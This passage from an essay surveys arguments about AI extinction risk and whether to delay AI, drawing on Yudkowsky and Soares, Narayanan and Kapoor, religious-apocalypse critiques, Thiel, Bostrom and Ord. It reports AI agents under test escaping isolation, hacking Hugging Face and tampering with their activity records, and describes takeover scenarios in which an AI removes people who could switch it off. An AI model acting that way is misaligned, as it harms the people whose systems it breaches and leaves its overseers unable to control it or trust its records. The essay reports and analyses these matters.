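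In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates a 50% chance of a clear warning before AI becomes too powerful to stop. By a warning he means a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of September 11th did. He is hopeful because present systems are erratic, so one of them may do something horrible too early and get caught. A more capable system might wait. If he is right, there is an even chance that the world will have to get powerful AI right without such a warning.

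### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think trial and error is bound to fail with superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods, every human will die. They want a worldwide halt to its development.

Their argument starts with how engineers make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and they can't read its aims from the numbers afterwards. Good behaviour in training is also a poor guide to what the system will pursue once it has more choices. Evolution gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants used their intelligence to invent sweeteners that supply almost none, which would have been hard to predict from watching those ancestors eat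 fruit.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI's aims to drift from its makers' intentions in similar ways. They argue that almost any large aim is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a superintelligence would have reasons to get people out of the way even if it didn't hate them. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they expect that it would, just as a beginner playing a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat her.

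One objection is that testing weaker systems first could reveal bad aims. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a weak system can't take over, so testing it doesn't show what a system that could take over would do, and the first real test comes when failure is already fatal. Their reply is strong against the claim that good behaviour so far proves safety, but less so against the claim that experience with weaker systems helps, since engineers learn a good deal about bridges from models that never carry real traffic.

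Alexander is more hopeful because today's chatbots seem surprisingly friendly. They also appear to have a general idea of what people mean by "good", so training that rewards good behaviour in some cases may improve their behaviour in others. If AI becomes a competent safety researcher before it becomes dangerous, millions of copies could work on the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system can understand human values without caring about them, and that a system with bad aims would make a poor safety researcher. Alexander takes the second point seriously, which is partly why he puts the risk at 20% rather than close to zero.

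A recent incident provides evidence for both sides. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI tested the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 AI agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. OpenAI had asked for none of this, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training gives engineers only limited control over what a system will do. But people found out and investigated, and no one died, so trial and error is still working so far.

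The book's title claims near-certainty, which requires every step of the argument to be nearly certain. A reader might give an 80% chance to each of four steps: people build a superintelligence, its aims differ from theirs, those aims are incompatible with human survival, and nobody manages to stop it. If each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all four is about 41%. That reader would reject the title's claim but still have every reason to be frightened.

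### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They also expect people to remain in control of AI.

They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from adopting those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around the new source of power, which took decades. Hospitals and banks can't safely hand serious decisions to a machine just because it passes an exam, so they move slowly, and regulators often slow them further. The delay gives people time to find faults, as they did with aircraft.

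Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone brings power. They argue that a clever system can do little without access to money, machinery and other people's computers, and that its owners can limit that access, monitor what it does and keep a way to shut it down. They also answer the old fear that an AI told to make paperclips would turn the whole world into paperclips. They say a machine so bad at understanding instructions would fail at many small tasks before anyone trusted it with a large one.

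This is a good answer to the paperclip story, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear a machine that understands its instructions but pursues a different goal. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat that as a problem for engineers to find and correct during development, so the disagreement is again about whether tests on weaker systems can reveal it.

The argument about slow adoption is convincing for jobs and the economy. It applies less to AI research, where a company that invents a better system can start using it the same day. Alexander guesses that once AI is able to do most office jobs, it will take about ten years to actually do half of them, but only about four years to surpass human geniuses in most fields. If he is right, superhuman AI will exist before ordinary AI has finished spreading, and slow adoption by hospitals and banks won't protect anyone from an accident inside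 an AI company. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, even though it hadn't adopted them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply would be that AI research has its own sources of delay, including limited computing power, long training runs and the need to test ideas in the real world. The dispute then depends on the numbers Cunningham and colleagues are trying to estimate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that observers are similarly divided between those who expect fully automated AI research and those who see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

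### How likely is extinction?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe vary widely. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,700 published AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. Both sets of estimates predate the evidence from 2026.

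The more recent estimates come from individuals. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he also warned most people could die, but it gives no probability. Alexander's 20% is the chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else, such as a dictatorship with abhorrent values, will permanently curtail human potential. Together, his figures imply a 44% chance of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, more than double the 20% people usually quote.

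None of these people has a track record on this question, and none can acquire one. Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting what would happen within a few years, and AI researchers are experts at building AI, which doesn't make them experts at predicting its effects. People who worry most about AI are also more likely to study its dangers and publish an estimate. This uncertainty justifies a wide range of estimates, but even the low end isn't reassuring. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.4% chance of extinction means an expected loss of about 33 million lives, roughly half the number of people who die each year. At 5%, the expected loss is 410 million.

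Still, the calculation about delay depends instead on how much the risk would fall if people took longer, and hardly anyone has estimated that. Alexander comes closest. He thinks a really good safety team with plenty of computing power and years to work would leave the risk 20 percentage points lower than a mediocre team in a hurry. If a year's delay achieved even a thousandth of that improvement, it would cut the risk by 1 in 5,000. That would be enough to justify the delay if AI would prevent 1% of deaths, which requires a cut of 1 in 13,000, but not if AI would prevent 10%, which requires 1 in 1,300.

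## Is the expectation of an approaching end a religious idea in secular form?

People have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and some critics think today's expectations about superintelligence belong to the same tradition. They argue that optimists are waiting for a version of heaven and pessimists for a version of Judgement Day, with a machine in place of God.

### Heaven on earth

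The best-known version of this charge is Eric Voegelin's, which predates the field of AI. In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), he accused movements such as communism and Nazism of "immanentizing" the eschaton, or trying to achieve within the world what Christians had left to God. His complaint later became the slogan "Don't immanentize the eschaton", which Ferraresi (2025) explains as a warning against turning hopes for the next world into political programmes.

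Voegelin traced the habit to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages to match the three persons of the Trinity. Joachim expected the Antichrist, a final world tyrant, to usher in the third age soon. His followers settled on 1260, according to First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*. Voegelin objected that nobody can know what the last age will be, because nobody has seen the whole of history. The habit is also dangerous in practice, because almost any number of deaths can seem justified to people who believe they are building a perfect and permanent future.

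The charge fits some accelerationists quite well. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) traces the hope of defeating death from scripture into modern science. St Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise imperishable. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet and Benjamin Franklin thought people would eventually conquer death through reason. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine minds to merge by 2050, with much longer lives and an end to hunger. E/acc's founders, who speak of the "will of the universe", claim the kind of knowledge Voegelin thought nobody could have.

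But Voegelin's slogan doesn't help anyone tell a foolish ambition from a good one. For most of history, a promise to rid the world of smallpox would have sounded like a promise about the next life, but vaccination eventually eradicated it. Someone who wants to end ageing may not be making a mistake either. The charge also fits poorly with people who want to halt AI, since they are trying to prevent the end of history. It works better as a warning about conduct, which applies to everyone. Hughes fears that violence becomes more likely when all sides believe humanity's fate is at stake.

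### The apocalyptic pattern

Scholars of religion have made the comparison in more detail. Robert Geraci's 2008 article "Apocalyptic AI" examines the futures imagined by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which AI creates what Geraci calls a "fantastic paradise". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds six stages in most religious stories of the end: the world is corrupt, a prophet warns of a cataclysm, a time of suffering follows, humanity's survival is in doubt, a higher power steps in, and a perfect age begins. The table simplifies this scheme and applies it to both camps in the argument about AI.

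| | Christian apocalypse | People who fear AI | People who want AI sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt present | A world full of sin | Companies racing to build what they can't control | Stagnation, disease and ageing |
| Prophecy | Christ will return | Superintelligence will escape human control | Superintelligence will bring abundance |
| Trial | The Great Tribulation and the Antichrist | A struggle to stop AI or make it safe | Lost jobs, upheaval and opponents of progress |
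| The saved | The faithful | Everyone or no one | Everyone, or those who merge with machines |
| Last age | A new heaven and a new earth | Extinction, or a good future with safe AI | Plenty for all, perhaps without death |

The right-hand column describes views that people actually hold. The Alliance for the Future, a Washington group that opposes what it calls panic about AI, blames decades of stagnation for America's greatest problems and says AI is here "to give us back our future". Cosmos Institute's *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism* calls the pessimists' warnings "almost eschatological", but also finds that for extreme optimists technology has replaced religion as the way to salvation. The writer Thomas Moynihan, whom *The Christian resonance of AI Apocalypse* (2024) quotes at length, thinks both camps believe in a threshold beyond which everything recognisably human may dissolve.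 He sees their disagreement as an old European quarrel between people who dread the climax of history and people who are impatient for it.

The saved remnant is the most revealing of these elements. Hughes observes that most believers in a coming singularity expect to be among the lucky ones who merge with superintelligence. Moravec warned that humans who stay too long on "slow Earth" may be eaten, their matter and energy put to other uses. Thelot adds that the people who imagine such futures are mostly Western men, and that only those who can afford the technology would escape. This is a good reason to ask accelerationists who will get the extra years of life, and when.

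The comparison is much weaker as an argument against the forecasts themselves. Thelot combines beliefs that different people hold into a single "doomer" story. The people who want to leave their bodies behind are mostly optimists, while those who expect a machine with the wrong goals to kill everyone are mostly pessimists. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction includes no group that is saved, as is clear from their title.

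The pattern is also very easy to fit. One of Thelot's own examples, an asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, has a threat, a warning, a fight for survival and a rescue. Yet asteroids are real, and one probably killed off the dinosaurs. When an astronomer announces that another is on its way, the sensible response is to check her calculations. Thelot concludes from their resemblance to old prophecies that AI warnings are "of less concern in the making of policy", but that doesn't follow. Moynihan, more carefully, accepts the resemblance and still thinks that a mind vaster than our own would be a cause for concern.

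Where a belief comes from does matter when people would hold it whatever the evidence. Someone who grew up on sermons about the last days, or on films about killer robots, may find an AI catastrophe too easy to imagine. That is a reason for her to distrust her gut feeling that the risk is 20%, but not a measurement of how fast software is improving.

### Two hundred failed prophecies

Thelot counts more than 200 entries in Wikipedia's list of dates predicted for an apocalypse, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Such a poor record should presumably lower the probability people start from when they hear a new prediction.

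A formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a crude estimate of how much past failures should count against a new prediction. If someone starts with no idea how often a thing succeeds and then sees it fail *n* times in a row, they should give the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. After 200 failures, that is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. Evidence can raise this starting point. If the evidence about AI is ten times as likely to appear when a catastrophe is coming as when none is, 0.5% becomes about 5%. To reach Scott Alexander's 20%, the evidence has to be about fifty times as likely. So people who predict disaster need good evidence to overcome the record of failed predictions, but they don't need an impossible amount.

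They can reply that the record is biased, because nobody would be alive to record a prediction of extinction that came true. Survivors will always find that every past prediction of extinction failed, even if such predictions are quite often right.

This objection has some force, but less than it seems. Most of the prophets on the list expected events that people would have survived to notice, such as the return of Christ. Survival is also evidence, as an example from the philosopher John Leslie suggests. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner, and he finds himself alive. He couldn't have found himself dead, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. In the same way, if each of 200 prophecies had carried a 10% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would have been less than one in a billion. The prophets' record therefore counts against them, though philosophers disagree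 about how far to press this kind of reasoning. The record is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody was building one in 1260.

A better reply is that AI forecasts include a mechanism. Hughes quotes a list, presumably written by a believer in the singularity, of differences between the singularity and the Rapture, the moment when some Christians expect God to carry believers up to heaven. It includes the claims that people cause the singularity themselves, that the outcome is uncertain, that unbelievers suffer no revenge, and that evidence supports the belief. Only the last bears on whether the forecast is true. Joachim's followers could do little to test their date except wait for it, but a forecast of an intelligence explosion can be proved wrong much earlier. If AI took over more and more of the research and each doubling of efficiency still took longer than the one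 before, believers would have to revise the forecast.

A forecast that gives a mechanism is easier to check, but it can still be wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s because population was outgrowing the food supply. He stated his reasons and didn't rely on scripture, but he was wrong, largely because farmers raised their yields. His failure ought to worry AI forecasters more than Joachim's, since his reasoning looks more like theirs.

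Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is harder to check than most, because they hold that good behaviour in a weak system is little evidence of how a strong one will behave. They gave this reason in advance, so it isn't an excuse made up after a failed prediction. But if AI agents breaking into another company makes their theory more likely, then years without such incidents must make it at least slightly less likely.

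Some visionary predictions have also come true. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626) describes an island whose scientists build flying machines and submarines and prolong life. First Things' *Voyages to the End of the World* points out that later inventors fulfilled almost all of his scientific prophecies. Superintelligence, like the things Bacon imagined, is something people might one day build, so his record offers some comfort to optimists but doesn't reassure anyone who hopes that superintelligence is impossible.

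### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The essay on Bacon is by Sam Wolfe and Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Thiel turns the religious comparison around. He agrees that modern technology could cause an apocalypse but thinks the fear of it may be even more dangerous. He has argued this in interviews, two essays with Wolfe, and private lectures in San Francisco in 2025 and Rome in March 2026.

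Thiel gives his fullest explanation in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024. He begins with two stories from the early twentieth century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which a charming humanitarian takes over the world and turns out to be the Antichrist. Thiel thinks both stories have a plot hole, because the Antichrist just gives hypnotic speeches and neither writer explains why everyone submits to him.

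Thiel finds the missing explanation in the atomic bomb. After 1945 people could imagine destroying the world, and a 1946 film presented the choice as "one world or none". He argues that people who are frightened enough will accept a government they would otherwise refuse. The Antichrist would therefore rise to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul. Thiel's modern example is Nick Bostrom, who has written that the world needs effective global governance to deal with dangerous technologies. Thiel says such a government would have to monitor every keystroke to stop anyone from programming a forbidden AI. It would have no rivals to check its power, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

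Thiel also has a point about wording. "One world or none?" sounds like a choice with one acceptable answer. He rephrases it as "Antichrist or Armageddon?", which makes both options sound terrible, so people look for a third. He says people should worry about both, but much more about the Antichrist, because no one else is worried. That reasoning is weak, because neglect may make one more person's attention more useful, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, also denies that Thiel is alone in talking about it.

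Much of this argument doesn't depend on the theology. Bostrom also counts a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a worldwide AI authority would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 3%. If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the authority is worth having only if its chance of becoming such a tyranny is below about 2%. If tyranny is half as bad, the limit is about 4%. Thiel's case depends on how likely the authority is to become tyrannical, and one that only inspected the largest data centres would presumably be less likely to do so than one that read everybody's messages.

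The history of nuclear weapons provides a partial test of Thiel's theory. In the 1940s Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, agreed that without world government there would be atomic war. Eighty years later there has been neither, which supports Thiel's belief in a third way but counts against his account of how the Antichrist would take over. Decades of talk about nuclear Armageddon and treaties to limit the weapons have not produced a world government. AI could turn out differently if the danger seemed closer or if enforcement needed more surveillance.

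Thiel goes further in his lectures. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". This is unfair to at least Yudkowsky, who wants to halt superintelligence, a small part of science, and Bostrom, who co-founded an association that promotes using technology to enhance human beings.

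In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, Lichtenberg (2026) objects that this kind of language closes the debate, because if people who regulate AI are serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. He also notes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. In *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*, Bove (2026) reports a complaint by the Italian bishops' newspaper *Avvenire* that the description covers anyone who puts limits on progress. Thiel's financial interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to examine the argument closely.

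### The restrainer

If the Antichrist is coming, something must have held him back so far. In his second letter to the Thessalonians, Paul mentions a restraining power, in Greek the *katechon*, and assumes that his readers know what he means. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defended the Nazi dictatorship, considered the idea very important. WIRED's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* finds that Thiel's language often follows papers in which the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver criticised Schmitt.

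For Thiel, the katechon is whatever holds back a totalitarian world state. In his lectures he called the United States the natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist. A country strong enough to prevent a world government might also be strong enough to become one.

Thiel knows the idea is dangerous. At his lectures in Oxford, people handed out T-shirts with the words "Don't immanentize the katechon". Ferraresi reads the slogan as a warning against treating the restrainer as something people can identify and control. A government that believed it was all that stood between humanity and the Antichrist, or between humanity and extinction, could excuse almost anything it did, so the slogan is also a fair warning to people who want a worldwide halt to AI. Thiel doesn't always heed the warning. According to Reason, he spoke warmly of an anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad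 stuff" because the communists were so much worse.

Theologians have criticised Thiel for being too specific. Christensen, in *Antichrist or Armageddon?*, points out that Paul never explains what the restraining force, or katechon, is. Theologians at the University of Innsbruck, quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel Antichrist Fiasco Sparks International Concern*, object to his linking the Antichrist and the katechon to particular present-day people and institutions. Such attempts have a poor record. Thiel and Wolfe themselves list earlier suspects, including Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt. If failed prophecies lower the starting probability of an AI catastrophe, these failures should also lower the probability that anyone has correctly identified the Antichrist's helpers.

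Christensen also accuses Thiel of profiting from surveillance tools that could help build the system he fears. Hypocrisy aside, this raises a problem for the argument. A secret police force can't employ enough people to read a billion citizens' messages every day, but a capable AI could read them all. Faster progress in AI might therefore make a permanent tyranny easier to establish, even without a global regulator.

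Thiel answers that a society without growth would be worse. When the economy stops growing, one person can gain only at another's expense, and he expects politics to become nastier and more totalitarian as a result. He may be right, but that is an argument against stopping growth altogether. Economies grew for two centuries before anyone trained a large AI model, so a pause in training the largest ones needn't end growth.

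## Does speed matter much if all future people count?

So far, the harm of delay has meant deaths among people already alive. A total utilitarian also counts everyone who might live later. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that total utilitarians still have hardly any reason to hurry if hurrying is at all dangerous, even though counting future people at first seems to make speed far more urgent. It seems urgent because the stars are already burning and almost none of their energy benefits anyone. Bostrom estimated how many lives that energy could support, and the number is enormous.

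### Ten trillion lives a second

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars (a one followed by thirteen zeros, or ten trillion). Bostrom borrows an estimate that a very advanced civilization could use a single star to perform 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

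human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay costs about 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so this comes to around 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

These figures assume that a simulated brain would be a person with her own experiences. For anyone who doubts that, Bostrom gives a lower estimate that counts only biological humans. If ten billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people. Each second of delay would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, whereas about two people actually die each second.

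The ten trillion people never exist, because a civilization that starts colonizing space later has less time before the stars burn out. A total utilitarian counts each happy life that is never lived as a loss, even though nobody dies. On this view, bringing space colonization forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity could.

### Why safety comes first

Hurrying might also make it less likely that anyone colonizes space at all. Suppose that a civilization spread across the supercluster would last a billion years, and that every year of it would be equally good. Extinction beforehand would lose the whole billion years. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point therefore gains, on average,

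1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years

of that civilization. A delay of ten million years would cost the same amount, so a total utilitarian should accept any shorter delay in return for the extra percentage point of safety. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years", since galaxies last for billions of years. He concludes that a total utilitarian can replace the instruction to maximize expected utility with a simpler one, which is to minimize existential risk.

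The same sum also works in reverse. Arriving one year sooner adds one year to a billion, so it makes survival better by one part in a billion. That justifies a rise in the risk of extinction of only about one in a billion. (The limit is slightly lower if humanity already has a substantial chance of dying out, because the extra year is worth nothing unless people survive to enjoy it.)

Both results depend on how long the future would last, not on how many people would live in it. Whether the supercluster would hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸, the number multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction equally, so it cancels out.

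| Length of the future | Longest delay worth accepting to cut extinction risk by one percentage point | Largest rise in extinction risk worth accepting to arrive a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in 1 million |
| 500 million years | 5 million years | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in 1 billion |

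The third row doesn't require space travel. Tarsney notes in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that people who never left Earth could still survive for some 500 million years, until the Sun made the planet too hot for complex life. Tyler Cowen's view is closest to the first row. He has said that advanced civilization will probably last another 600 or 700 years, which helps explain why he cares so much about growth.

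Besides letting stars burn out, delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach each year, because the universe is expanding. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calculates that the annual loss is about one part in five billion. On that figure, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify a delay of about 50 million years. Paul Christiano reached a similar estimate more simply, according to an encyclopedia entry edited by Pablo (2023). He reasoned that the universe is roughly ten billion years old, so it would be surprising if its usefulness were declining by much more than one part in ten billion a year.

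The economist Robin Hanson argues in *What Is At Stake?* that people have exaggerated how much depends on us, because other civilizations will control the whole universe within a billion years. But he estimates that our descendants have about a billion years before they meet these civilizations, give or take a factor of ten. Even if they have only 100 million years, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would be worth a million years of delay.

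Counting all future people makes delay much easier to justify. If only living people counted, a year's delay that led to 620,000 deaths would have to cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 13,000 to be worthwhile. For a total utilitarian who expects a billion-year future, a cut of 1 in a billion is enough. A safety programme that cut the risk by 1 in 5,000 would be worth a delay of up to 200,000 years. But a delay could still do more harm than good if it left humanity exposed to other dangers for longer.

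### If progress brings the end closer

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that the future ends on a fixed date, so starting earlier leaves more time to enjoy. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what happens if progress also brings the end forward. He imagines a burst of effort that permanently puts everything, including science, the economy and moral norms, a year ahead of schedule.

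Some possible ends to humanity, such as an asteroid impact, would come on the same date however fast technology advances. Others come when civilization reaches a certain stage, as when somebody discovers a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that extinction soon follows. If all progress happens a year earlier, that discovery does too.

An example shows why the difference matters. Suppose humanity has only five years left, and the quality of life in those years would be 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. In a sixth year, it would have been 15.

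| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 60 |
| Progress a year ahead, same end date | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 65 |
| Progress a year ahead, end a year sooner | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | extinct | 50 |

With a fixed end date, people skip a year worth 10 and gain one worth 15, so the total rises by 5. If the end also comes a year sooner, they skip the year worth 10 without gaining another, so the total falls by 10, even though life in each of the first four years is better than it would have been. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song overall.

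The result holds even if quality rises less steadily. Ord shows in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that whatever happens in the middle cancels out, because it happens in both versions. If the end date is fixed, each year of advance gains roughly the quality of the final year minus the quality of the present one. If progress brings the end forward, each year of advance loses roughly the quality of the present year. Neither figure depends directly on how long the future lasts, whereas the loss from extinction does. That is why Ord, like Bostrom, finds it hard for speed to compete with safety. For a million-year future spent mostly at a high level of quality, he finds that advancing everything by a year does about as much good as improving the chance of survival by one in a million, which he thinks would be much easier to achieve.

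A permanent increase in the rate of progress would matter more. If society achieved in every 100 years what would otherwise have taken 101, and the end came correspondingly sooner, people would pass through the same stages but spend about 1% less time in each. Over a billion years, they would lose about ten million years rather than one. Ord doubts that many inventions have such a lasting effect, because somebody else would usually have made them later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably made it arrive earlier rather than permanently speeding up history.

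The good record of progress so far can't show which kind of end humanity faces. Ord thinks advocates of progress have left a gap in their case, though he says he isn't arguing that progress is bad. Economists may have missed this gap because they often model a future that never ends, in which there is always a better year to bring forward. This reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme, in which the organizer pays earlier investors with later investors' money and relies on never running out of new ones.

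### Betting on a fixed end

Someone who doesn't know which kind of end humanity faces can still calculate whether an advance is a good bet. In the series above, an advance gains 5 if the end is fixed and loses 10 if progress drives it, so it is worth making if the chance of a fixed end is more than two thirds. In general, that chance has to exceed the quality of the present year divided by the quality of the final one. Ord gives an example in which the final years are ten times as good as the present, so any chance above 10% is enough. He considers this a promising way to rescue the case for progress.

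*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that civilizations that last until outside forces end them at a fixed time are likely to be more valuable than those that destroy themselves. A civilization that destroyed itself ended sooner, and it probably hadn't spread far or governed itself well. This is a reason to choose the policy that suits the longer-lasting civilizations. But the essay concludes that people should slow down if progress-driven ends are fifteen times as likely as fixed ones and futures with fixed ends are only ten times as valuable.

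That comparison uses the wrong quantities, because the total value of the two futures doesn't determine whether an advance is a good bet. In Ord's model, if the end is progress-driven, an advance loses one year at today's quality, however good or bad the rest of that future would have been. If such ends are fifteen times as likely as fixed ones, the chance of a fixed end is 1 in 16, and the advance is a good bet if the final year would be more than sixteen times as good as this one.

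A total utilitarian who believes Bostrom's estimates would value a final year with 10²³ people at least a trillion times as much as a year with eight billion, so even a minute chance that humanity's end date is fixed would make speeding up progress worthwhile. Ord's objection is much more troubling for someone who expects life to become, say, twice as good and then stop improving, since she would need at least a 50% chance of a fixed end date. But the total utilitarian can't conclude that she should hurry, because this calculation assumes that faster progress doesn't affect whether humanity survives. For her, even a tiny increase in the risk of extinction would outweigh the gain.

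Nobody can advance everything at once. A company that develops AI a year sooner does little to advance courts, treaties or most safety research. Ord observes that if advancing everything would do harm, but advancing some parts would do good, then advancing the remaining parts must do even more harm. Advocates of differential development start from the same idea.

### Christiano on why progress must level off

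Christiano challenged the usual argument for progress years before Ord did. He agreed that technology had made life much better, and he thought this was because better tools improve the lives of the people who have them and help them invent the next ones. But these gains can't keep compounding for as long as humanity might last. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be 10⁸⁶ times its present size, or about a million of today's world economies for every atom in the observable universe. So progress must eventually slow almost to nothing, and humanity may then continue for a very long time with nearly everything useful already discovered.

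It would make little difference to those people whether the discoveries had come a year earlier. Suppose quality of life goes from 10 to 12 to 14 and then stays at 14. A one-year advance turns the series into 12, 14, 14 and so on. The first two years each improve by 2, for a total gain of 4, and every later year is unchanged. Ord's formula for a fixed end also gives 4, the difference between 14 and 10. Christiano's own example replaces the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

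An extra year at the final level is worth a great deal if that level includes billions of inhabited planets, but it is still only one year out of a very long future. The chance of having that future at all matters much more.

Christiano also considered whether a more advanced society would cope better with threats to its survival. It might cope better with natural threats. Technological progress doesn't affect when asteroids arrive, so a society that learns to deflect them a year sooner spends one year less unprotected. But Ord infers from the fossil record that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 per year. Christiano thought that people would create nearly all the really dangerous problems themselves. If so, faster progress would bring the problems forward at almost the same rate as the means of solving them, and which kinds of progress came first would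 matter more than the overall speed.

He didn't enjoy reaching this conclusion. He believed that most people underestimated how much growth and technology improve lives. He also believed that the usual argument for progress was right for anyone concerned only with the next hundred years, or perhaps even five hundred. He thought faster AI progress in particular would hugely benefit people now alive.

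### Counting later welfare for less

Economists often use a discount rate, which gives welfare less weight the later it comes. Even a low rate greatly changes the comparison between speed and safety. At 1% a year, postponing a good future by a year reduces its value by about 1%, whether it would last a thousand years or a billion. Arriving a year sooner would therefore justify an increase in extinction risk of about one percentage point. For a billion-year future, that is ten million times the increase that would be justified without discounting.

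Bostrom says that some discounting wouldn't change his conclusions, but the rate would have to be tiny. Even at one part in a million a year, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify a delay of only 10,000 years.

But discounting welfare itself is hard to defend. At 1% a year, saving one life today would be as good as saving about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Economists have better reasons for discounting money, because people can invest it and an extra dollar will do less good if future people are richer. Neither reason applies to welfare. Ord also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to *when* others received a benefit, however impatient they might be about their own.

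Discounting also doesn't give advocates of progress quite the argument they want. Someone who discounts future welfare can favour faster progress even if it reduces total welfare, but only because she gives less weight to the people who lose out. Ord describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

### Cruelty now, and the danger of stopping

Ord's argument about a progress-driven end depends on the present year being worth having. Someone who thinks that the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs all the good in human lives will disagree that it is. For her, the series of yearly values might begin at −10 and rise as cheap meat substitutes and better laws end factory farming. Skipping the first year would then raise the total by 10, even if humanity's end also came a year sooner.

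The reply is sound if progress ends the cruelty. But technology also made factory farming possible, and growing wealth could expand it before anything replaced it. Accelerationists would also have to accept that civilization currently does more harm than good, which few of them believe.

Progress might also be valuable because the alternative is stagnation. Ord's calculation compares the expected course of history with the same course shifted by a year, so it doesn't show that people would be better off if progress stopped. In the earlier series, five years of progress were worth 60, while five years stuck at 10 would have been worth 50. But if progress caused the extinction after year five, a society that stayed at 10 for seven years would have done better, with a total of 70. So the case against stagnation depends on how long a stagnant society would survive.

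Some people think a society that stopped growing wouldn't survive long, and compare it to a bicycle that falls over when it stops. This may be true, but Ord points out that the argument supports steady growth rather than ever-faster growth. If an economy is stable when it grows by 3–5% a year, there is good reason to speed it up from 2%, and perhaps none to speed it up from 5%. Growth would also still have its dangers even if society needed it. People might have to accept progress that shortened the future because standing still would end it sooner.

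### How secure is the case for safety?

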